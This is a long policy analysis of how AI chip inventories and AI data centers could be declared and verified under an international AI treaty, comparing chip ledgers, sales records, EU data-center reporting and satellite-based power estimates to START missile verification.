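An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or 15,824, which counts as one H100-equivalent. A hypothetical chip that performs 3,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers would score 3,000 × 8, or 24,000, and count as about 1.5 H100-equivalents.

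Multiplying by the number of bits matters because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^20 operations per second without specifying a format. That equals about 101,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers, but only half as many working on 8-bit numbers.

A chip's computing value is in one respect more accurate than a missile's attributed number of warheads. All chips of one type have nearly the same capacity, while a missile might carry fewer warheads than the treaty counted. But the value measures only speed, and large models also need a lot of memory, so the draft also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. For example, it would cover a cluster of 17 chips that each had an H100's memory and a sixth of its speed, although together they would be slower than three H100s.

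It is harder to define who holds a chip than who held a missile. One company may own the chip, a second may run the building that houses it, and a third may use it to train a model. If all three declared it, the register would list it three times. The simplest rule would be for the site's operator to declare every chip there and name its owner. Chips away for repair could stay in the entry for their home site, as visiting bombers did under START.

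Declarations of AI chips could also list sites, but this would raise the same worry the Soviets had about giving coordinates. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow states, as a last resort, to attack covered clusters used to develop a prohibited AI, so a register of cluster locations would also be a list of targets.

START's five-day deadline for reporting changes would need to be adjusted somewhat for chips. If 5 percent of a holder's 100,000 chips failed each year, about 14 would fail every day. Scher and colleagues avoid a constant stream of corrections by counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, much as START counted a silo until its owner had demolished it. They would have states update the register at least every 90 days, about twice as often as under START, and give 14 days' notice of every transfer. The international body that keeps the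 register would also have to approve each transfer in advance. This approval serves to keep chips away from certain buyers. The inventory doesn't need it, because a report within a few days of the transfer would keep the figures current.

The right to dispute a figure should carry over in full to chip inventories, because a government that had certified a company's figure would find it harder to accuse the company later. Between states, the draft would give the accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to explain. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would then decide whether there had been a violation. Since its decisions require consensus, either country could apparently block a finding against itself, as either party could in the START commission. Within one country, the government can examine a company's books and fine it.

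### A ledger that does not balance

The stock arithmetic that worked for missiles also works for an invented holder of AI chips.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 |
| Received | +30,000 |
| Scrapped | −4,000 |
| Transferred to other holders | −10,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 116,000 |
| Declared closing stock | 112,000 |
| Difference | 4,000 |

The number of missing chips equals the number scrapped, so an auditor would first check whether the holder had deducted the scrapped chips twice, perhaps once when technicians removed them from the servers and again when a recycler collected them. The shortfall could have many other explanations.

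| Explanation | Records that would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| Scrapped chips deducted twice | Serial numbers on the destruction certificates |
| 4,000 of the 30,000 had not arrived by the closing date | Supplier's shipping list and signed delivery receipts |
| Chips sent back under warranty or waiting for repair | Manufacturer's return and replacement records |
| Spare chips in a warehouse left out of the count | Warehouse stock list, then a visit |
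| Opening stock was really 96,000 | Earlier purchase invoices and stock counts |
| 14,000 chips transferred, not 10,000 | Entries of the companies that received them |
| Chips in small offices, below the register's threshold | Holder's own list of equipment and addresses |
| Theft | Security logs, insurance claim and police report |
| Secret sale, or a move to an undeclared site | Payments, freight records, and serial numbers that turn up elsewhere |

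A declaration can be correct and still not account for all of a company's chips. If only sites with more than 16 H100s had to be declared, a company could keep 4,000 of them in 250 offices, 16 in each, and declare none. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids splitting up chips to evade the register, but an auditor would have to show that evasion was the purpose.

Serial numbers make the inquiry much easier. The auditor starts with the opening list, adds the serial numbers of chips received, and removes those of chips scrapped or transferred. Any remaining serial numbers that aren't on the declared closing list belong to the 4,000 missing chips. The auditor can then ask the manufacturer and other holders about those particular chips. Without serial numbers, which START I did not require for silo missiles, the auditor would know only how many chips were missing.

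As with missiles, a dishonest holder could close the gap by reporting false eliminations, here by claiming to have scrapped 8,000 chips when it scrapped only 4,000. Baker suggests having inspectors watch the destruction, or requiring owners to store old chips until they are obsolete and then scrap them.

The holder could instead declare all 116,000 chips when only 112,000 were there. Shavit and Baker would have inspectors choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If they chose 100, they would have about a 97 percent chance of choosing at least one missing chip. Baker would also require sites to keep chips for a minimum time before sending them on, so that the holder could not claim that a missing chip had just been shipped.

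Whether 4,000 missing chips matter depends on how large a training run must be before it is banned. Scher and colleagues would ban runs of more than 10^24 operations. On their assumptions about efficiency, 4,000 H100s would reach that limit in about three days. If the limit were 10^26 operations, the same chips would need more than nine months to reach it, giving other states much longer to find them.

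### More like stored missiles than silos

At eight chips per server, the 4,000 missing chips would fill 500 servers, which would probably fit on a few trucks. Chips in a warehouse use no power and look like any other goods from outside, as did the stored missiles that American agencies could not count. The chips belong to companies, universities and individuals, who may sell them at any time. The two START governments owned their missiles and could order an inventory, but for chips each government would first need a law that compels private owners to report. One precedent is the 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to industry in the United States.

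How easy a cluster is to find depends largely on its size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate clusters of around 10,000 H100s. They are uncertain about finding clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 might be quite difficult to find. Their draft treaty requires every state to find and register all covered clusters within 120 days, but their timetable for the search puts the registration of clusters of 16 in the second year. A state could therefore miss the deadline in good faith and look much like one that was hiding chips.

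Baker and colleagues believe that most chips are in large clusters. If so, a register could cover most computing power before it covered most owners. The coverage needed depends on the agreement. Baker and colleagues are concerned with uses that require thousands of chips for several months, so they can ignore small holdings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers rules about which AI methods developers may use. Running an existing model takes relatively few chips, so checks on declared clusters would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all relevant clusters.

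The number of small owners may also grow. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that spreading chips among many small holders would make the chips much harder to bring under control later. It suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power over the internet instead. That would simplify the register but give the largest cloud companies more control over who can use AI chips.

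These difficulties are partly offset by how quickly hidden chips lose importance as newer ones appear, whereas a hidden missile keeps its value for decades. Suppose 5 percent of a country's computing power is unregistered, the registered part doubles every year, and nobody hides any more chips. After three years, the unregistered share would be about 0.7 percent. The share would shrink much more slowly under a treaty that slowed the production of new chips, and a hidden stock would matter most under such a treaty.

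### Production and sales records

Advanced AI chips are made in only a few places, which gives inspectors an advantage that START inspectors lacked. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations paper. In 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips at the level needed for efficient training. He thought it might be relatively straightforward to find out how many chips they produced.

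Chips go from the factory to other companies that cut, package and assemble them, and then to server makers and buyers. In Shavit's scheme, each company signs for what it receives, and the last company to sign for a missing item is responsible for it. The chain ends with an entry in the owner directory.

To detect a factory that reports fewer chips than it makes, Baker considers having inspectors install meters on its machines, compare its purchases of materials with its reported output, and monitor shipments at the gates. Scher and colleagues would also monitor the separate production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips. If the declared chips didn't account for all the memory produced, this could reveal undeclared chips. Accounting for rocket motors, which START I did not include, could have helped reveal hidden missile production in the same way.

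Investigators would have to rely on sales records for chips already sold. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. A government could compare these records with its companies' declarations. Even a secret state project probably bought its chips from a company that recorded the sale.

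Sales records are most reliable for the first buyer and less reliable for each later one. A smuggler can buy through an ordinary-looking company in a third country, so the original invoice is genuine but gives little information about where the chips are now. The people who keep the records may also be involved in the smuggling. ZDNet Korea reported that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to China. A second set of records, from the buyer or the shipping company, is therefore more useful than a closer look at the seller's.

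The records are also spread unevenly among countries. American investigators could probably obtain most of these records from Nvidia, TSMC and other companies in the United States or friendly countries, but they would depend on records in China for the chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei. China would in turn depend on records held abroad, and might suspect that American companies were underreporting sales to their own government. START inspectors, by contrast, faced the same kind of factory on both sides.

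### How many chips are untracked

Estimates of untracked chips are rough. In 2023 Shavit wrote that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips for machine learning, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had been smuggled into China. This range should be treated with caution because they favor strict controls and mention it only in passing.

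At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, the lower estimate would cost about $3 billion and the higher one $31 billion. American prosecutors have accused three people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Two billion dollars would buy about 64,000 H100s at that price. If the charges are true, the lower estimate is quite plausible, but the known cases are far from enough to support an estimate of 1 million.

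The United States doesn't track smuggled chips, but China may, since its government could order companies to report what they have. In an exchange of inventories, China would declare these chips, though it might hesitate if doing so exposed Chinese buyers and their suppliers to American sanctions. Negotiators would probably have to promise not to use the baseline as evidence of past smuggling. Otherwise, states would have a reason to start with a false figure.

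With good production records, analysts could estimate the number of untracked chips directly:

untracked chips = chips produced − chips certified as destroyed − chips declared

The result is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors matter. If factories had made 10 million chips and the production figure could be off by 1 percent, the result could be off by 100,000 chips, which equals the lower estimate of smuggling. The formula would reveal a very large hidden stock but could easily miss a stock of 20,000.

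### What companies would have to reveal

An inventory contains business secrets even if it includes no information about AI models. It would show rivals how much computing power a company has, where it is expanding, and which suppliers it depends on. Successive updates would also reveal large purchases before the company announced what they were for. If the inventory went to another country's government, the company might fear that the government would share it with competitors in that country.

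The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says ideal verification would show that another party is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. START I partly met this goal by making the totals for each base public and keeping the coordinates confidential. For chips, though, even a total for one site might reveal a company's plans, so governments would probably have to publish only national totals or broad ranges.

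Baker argues that states accepted comparable disclosures in nuclear arms control, including the locations of nuclear power facilities and missile bases. The comparison is encouraging for declaring locations but less so for declaring quantities, because neither government in START was competing for customers.

Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, a country's own government would examine complete sales records, while international inspectors would check limited samples. This would protect companies, but the other side would have to rely on records that a government it distrusts has already handled.

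A company could reduce this problem by passing its list through a cryptographic hash function to produce a short code that does not reveal the list but changes if anyone alters an entry. Shavit proposed this for records of AI training, and it should also work for lists of serial numbers. The company would submit the code on the baseline date and later show inspectors only the entries the inspectors chose. It would have to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, because serial numbers follow patterns that could otherwise let an outsider guess them.

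The random numbers would also hide duplicates, because two companies that declared the same chip would each add a different number and produce different codes. Somebody would still have to see all the serial numbers to check that each chip appeared only once, and the United States and China would have to agree on who.

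## Declared AI data centers and what imagery can confirm

AI chips draw power and give off heat when they are running, unlike chips in storage. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimates how much power the largest sites can use. As of November 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the New Carlisle site of Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic first, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

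An AI data center is more like a missile field than a missile depot. It can't move, takes about two years to build, and needs a lot of equipment outdoors. Its owner also has to tell regulators a good deal about it, though for energy policy and pollution control rather than treaty verification.

### The European reporting scheme

The European Union has one of the most detailed disclosure rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report to a European database every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, which is the electrical power of the computing equipment, without cooling and other overhead. Five hundred kilowatts is enough for only a few hundred AI chips.

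For each site, the operator reports:

- its name, owner, operator and type, and the month it began operating;
- its municipality;
- its installed IT power, total floor area and computer room area;
- the energy it used in a year, in total and for computing equipment alone;
- its water use, waste heat and renewable energy;
- its server capacity, storage capacity and data traffic;
- the amount of spare equipment in its power and cooling systems.

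This list doesn't include the number of AI chips. Server capacity comes from a standard test, and an operator can look up the result by the part number of the server's general-purpose processor.

The figures also lack a common date. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due on May 15, so a hall that opens on January 1, 2026 need not be reported until May 15, 2027, sixteen and a half months later. By contrast, START I gave a party five days to report a change. Operators report server capacity as of December 31, but they report a site's IT power as a weighted average if it changes during the year. A site that grows from 100 to 300 MW in the middle of the year would report about 200 MW, even though it was never that size.

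The public sees only national and EU totals. The Commission and the member state must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The published breakdown by size ends with a "very large" class for everything above 10 MW, so an 11 MW site and a 1,000 MW site fall into the same class.

This will change in part. On September 21, 2026, the Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which provides for a label for each site. According to Mondaq's *Data Centres*, the database will create the first labels by August 15, 2027, and they will be public. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), a draft from March, lists what the label shows: the site's name, operator, region, size class and starting date, along with ratings for energy and water efficiency. The main later change concerned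 nuclear energy, so the final label probably includes the same items.

The label would not give a site's power, whereas START I's public data gave the number of missiles at each base.

The rating scheme excludes sites used only for defense or civil protection, according to Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026). The first review, due by the end of 2028, may consider auditing the reported data, which suggests nobody will routinely audit it before then.

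### Permits, grid filings and announcements

Much of the public record on individual U.S. sites consists of local permits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use them. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators because they pollute the air. The permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often include the address, the owner and blueprints. Gas turbines also need a permit.

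Backup generators can often power the whole site at peak load, in which case their capacity is a rough measure of the site's total power. But some owners install far less backup capacity, and this is becoming more common at the largest sites. Permits also describe plans, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Some local governments don't publish permits online.

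Grid operators publish some information about large new customers. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new loads in 2024 that included many large data centers. These reports may miss a campus that generates its own power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposals, AI campuses of several gigawatts, intended to build and operate their own off-grid supply. Epoch AI, however, expects almost every site to connect to the grid eventually.

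Companies announce some figures themselves. Crusoe's impact report for 2024 gave the power capacity and number of chips for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Such statements can be ambiguous. TechSpot quotes Elon Musk as saying "110,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs are operational." A GB200 is a module with two B200 chips, so the literal meaning is 220,000 chips. In Epoch AI's experience, people who use such phrases usually mean single chips, which would make the total 110,000.

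Less information is available outside the EU and the United States. The British government's Data Centre Covenant of October 2026 makes sharing information with the government one of the conditions for extra support for "strategic" data centers, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). For China, *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives national counts for 2023, including 633 hyperscale and large data centers. Like the SALT II table, these counts include no locations.

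| Disclosure | What it offers | What a START-style entry would add |
|---|---|---|
| EU report | Municipality, IT power and yearly energy use | Coordinates, a fixed date, a site diagram, a count of chips, prompt notice of changes |
| US permits | Address, generators, planned buildings | What the owner has actually installed, in the same format for every site |
| Grid filings | Large new demand for power | What the power is for, and when the site starts to use it |
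| Company announcements | Some power figures and chip counts | Common definitions, and a duty to be complete and correct |

### Reading a site from above

An analyst may have only the name of a county to start from. When Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings on it from an Amazon site in Indiana. To tell a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory, they look for three features together:

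1. Cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top.
2. Backup generators, which stand in a row beside the building and may have visible exhaust stacks.
3. A substation, which in the United States looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China a building often covers it, but cables still come out.

The researchers follow construction with free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite. These are frequent but coarse, and show when crews clear land and put up buildings. Counting fans requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or better.

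The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and the cooling system has to be big enough to remove it. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the ground it covers. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

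total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

At one building of Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW of cooling by standard conversions. The cooling capacity must lie between the IT power and the total power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW.

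Building area matters less in this method, but it can reveal an error. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

### How large the errors are

Omaha is one of two sites whose true cooling capacity Epoch AI learned, and the model was almost exactly right for both. Where Epoch AI had a less direct reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of it. These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned it with the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to double the prediction.

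Epoch AI judges that, overall, its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. In September 2026 it ranked Colossus 2, the Tennessee data center of Musk's company SpaceX, as the largest in operation, at about 946 MW. A factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW. By November, New Carlisle ranked first, and the estimate for Colossus 2 had not changed. The estimates for the two sites differ by less than 10 percent, so their order is far from certain.

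Combining several kinds of evidence helps in estimating a data center's power. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six values for the total power of each building, from direct reports of capacity and from its own models of cooling and chips. The values ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Outsiders can check Epoch AI's arithmetic more easily than its counts from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images.

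### From power to chips

A site that can draw 300 MW in total has 250 MW for computing at a peak PUE of 1.2, and 214 MW at 1.4. The number of chips is that computing power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, network and other computing equipment.

The power per chip depends on the model:

- Nvidia's own server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 for other IT equipment, which makes 1.45.
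- Nvidia rates the B200 chips in its GB200 racks at up to 1.2 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's combined factor for servers and other IT equipment is 1.74, which makes 2.09.
- For a planned building at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 135 MW for about 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips, or 1.78 kilowatts each.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips, with PUE of 1.2 | Chips, with PUE of 1.4 |
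|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.45 kW | 172,000 | 148,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.78 kW | 140,000 | 120,000 |
| B200 | 2.09 kW | 120,000 | 103,000 |

Even if the 300 MW figure came from a reliable document, the site could have from 103,000 to 172,000 chips. If the analyst had instead estimated the 250 MW of IT power from the site's cooling equipment, an estimate that could be off by a factor of 1.4, the range would be about 85,000 to 240,000.

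The number of chips is also a poor guide to what a site can compute. Epoch AI therefore also gives capacity in H100-equivalents.

| Site | IT power | Capacity in H100s | H100s per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | about 1.2 million | about 1,200 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2,290 |

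The capacity of Colossus 2 is calculated from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which puts Horinger at 7 percent of it. The Omaha figures are from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. By these estimates, Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger does. Omaha's capacity would grow more than fourfold by 2028 while its power grew by two thirds, presumably because Google will install newer chips and replace some old ones. Satellite imagery would show the extra cooling but not the chip replacement.

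### What imagery cannot settle

Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip at a site from the chips its owner had at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025, for example, it assumes Nvidia's B200. This is a reasonable guess for a company with one main supplier. For Google's Omaha site, it estimates a mix of four kinds of Google chip.

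Imagery can often show that a building has begun operating. At Horinger, the researchers treated a building as operational when it was structurally complete and some of its cooling fans showed colored streaks. Satellite cameras often record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan appears streaked with color. Water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked in front were further signs. On this evidence, the site's IT power rose from 42 MW in June 2025 to 87 MW in May 2026 and 170 MW in August.

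None of these signs shows how full the halls are. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of the racks at Horinger are in use, a rate reported for the surrounding development area. The planned building could reportedly hold 100,000 chips, so the estimate is 76,000. If the true rate were 50 percent, the building would hold 50,000 chips, and some fans would still be turning. START I avoided this problem by counting every silo as loaded. A treaty could count every hall as full in the same way, but an owner with half-empty halls would have a reason to object.

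The European reports give the energy that a site's computing equipment uses in a year, which satellites can't measure. Suppose a site has 250 MW of installed IT power and its computing equipment uses 1.5 million megawatt-hours in a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 171 MW, or 68 percent of capacity. This average doesn't show whether the unused capacity was idle equipment or equipment running below its rated power, but the energy use is measured, and an inspector could check the meter.

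The user of a data center may be harder to identify than its owner. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 and Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI also suggests that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site, but marks this as speculative. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of these systems remotely, so a site's location doesn't show who is using it. One site may also run many jobs at once for several customers. Satellite images can't show whether those jobs train a new model or answer questions with an existing one.

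### Finding undeclared data centers

Large new data centers are hard to miss. The Abilene data center will cover more land than 450 soccer fields and need a few thousand construction workers for around two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* adds that the massive chillers are hard to hide. Epoch AI even found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

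The closest figure to a measured detection rate is Epoch AI's estimate of the share of the world's AI computing it has located. In November 2026 the estimate was 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Epoch AI calculates this share by comparing the capacity of the sites in its database with an estimate of all AI chips sold.

This figure understates what a determined search could find, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and had covered only 86 sites in September. A government with its own satellites and intercepted messages would do better. But the figure overstates the chance of finding a hidden site, because most owners in the database had announced their projects or applied for permits, and few had any reason to hide.

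Size is the biggest difficulty. Epoch AI's usual threshold is about 100 MW of IT power at full buildout, and it concedes that smaller sites are harder to find and could together hold a lot of computing power. Scher and colleagues thought agencies could probably locate clusters of 10,000 H100s, which need about 15 MW, but were unsure about clusters of 1,000, which need only 1.5 MW. These are judgments about what agencies could do, and their actual record is secret. The European threshold is lower still, at roughly 345 H100s, so the EU's database should include many sites that no satellite search would pick out.

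Not all AI data centers have external cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

Analysts are also more likely to notice a construction site the longer the work lasts. Suppose they have a hypothetical 10 percent chance of noticing it each month. Over a two-year project, their chance of noticing it at least once is 1 − 0.9^24, or about 92 percent. If the building already exists and the owner needs only six months, the chance falls to about 47 percent. Both results assume that the monthly chances are independent, which they are not if the analysts never look at that region.

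The EU could replace such guesses with data by using the same test as for silos. Analysts would list the data centers they could find in a member state before seeing the confidential database, and the Commission would count how many registered sites in each size class were on the list. The share found would be an upper limit on the share of hidden sites that analysts could expect to find.

### Which START devices would help

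Dated coordinates would be the easiest to adopt. START I gave coordinates to the nearest minute, which at Russian latitudes covers about two square kilometers. That is precise enough for an isolated campus like Abilene, which is larger than that. In a business park like the one in New Albany, where three companies have data centers close together, owners would have to give seconds as well, as START required for nearby sites that looked alike. Coordinates would add little for the largest sites, since anyone can already look them up, but would be more useful for sites below 100 MW.

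A site diagram would help more, provided it showed more than outlines. If the owner marked the type and number of cooling units on each building, analysts would not mistake condensers for cooling towers, as Epoch AI did at Fairwater. The diagram should also show who operates each building. Prometheus consists of weatherproof tents, rented space and Meta's own buildings, according to a description quoted in beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI had to piece together its estimate of 691 MW from land-use maps, turbine permits and images.

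Prompt notice of expansion would help most. The record for the power of a single data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, and Horinger's IT power nearly doubled in three months, so yearly reports would soon be out of date. With notice 30 days before a new hall opens, analysts would know when to order a high-resolution image, and they could compare the cooling equipment it shows with the declared power. For a change of chips inside an existing hall, a notice might be the only sign, and confirming the change would take an inspector or the chip ledgers described in the previous section.

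Within the EU, governments already see confidential figures for individual sites, while the public sees totals. A treaty would give a rival government the same access, which is a much bigger step. But the parties to START accepted that step for missile silos because the other side's satellites had already photographed most of what they would declare. Confidential exchange might work for data centers for the same reason.

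### Security and commercial objections

The objection that a list of data centers could help an attacker is weak for the locations of large sites, because many of these, including Colossus 2's, are already public. Uptime Intelligence has identified more than 350 publicly announced projects for campuses above 100 MW, and Epoch AI publishes satellite pictures of individual sites with their equipment labeled.

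The objection is stronger for small or military sites, which may not be public, and for details of the equipment. The EU collects information on the spare capacity in each site's power and cooling systems. A saboteur would find that more useful than an address, because it would reveal which failures would shut the site down. A site diagram can leave such details out, as START diagrams left out structures that held warheads.

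Companies have mostly objected on commercial grounds. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), an industry association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, asked in its comments on the European scheme for "additional safeguards" for some of the reported data. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and the association had secured the regulation's confidentiality clause. The final wording differs from the industry's proposal by only a couple of words, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. Members of the European Parliament have demanded that the Commission remove the clause (Investigate Europe, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

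Kristina Irion, a legal scholar quoted in IViR's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to keep datacentre emissions secret*, argues that the clause violates EU law and that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Her approach makes sense for a treaty too, because some items in a declaration are still much more secret than others. A rival can already estimate a site's power to within a factor of 1.4 in most cases. It can also buy analysis from SemiAnalysis, which sells companies a data center model based partly on satellite imagery. Withholding a site's power therefore hides the figure more from the public than from competitors.

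Secrecy about chips and customers protects more, because rivals can't learn from a photograph how full the halls are, which chips are in them or who rents them, and companies often keep their rental agreements secret. These are also the facts a foreign government would most need to know, since it can estimate the power for itself.
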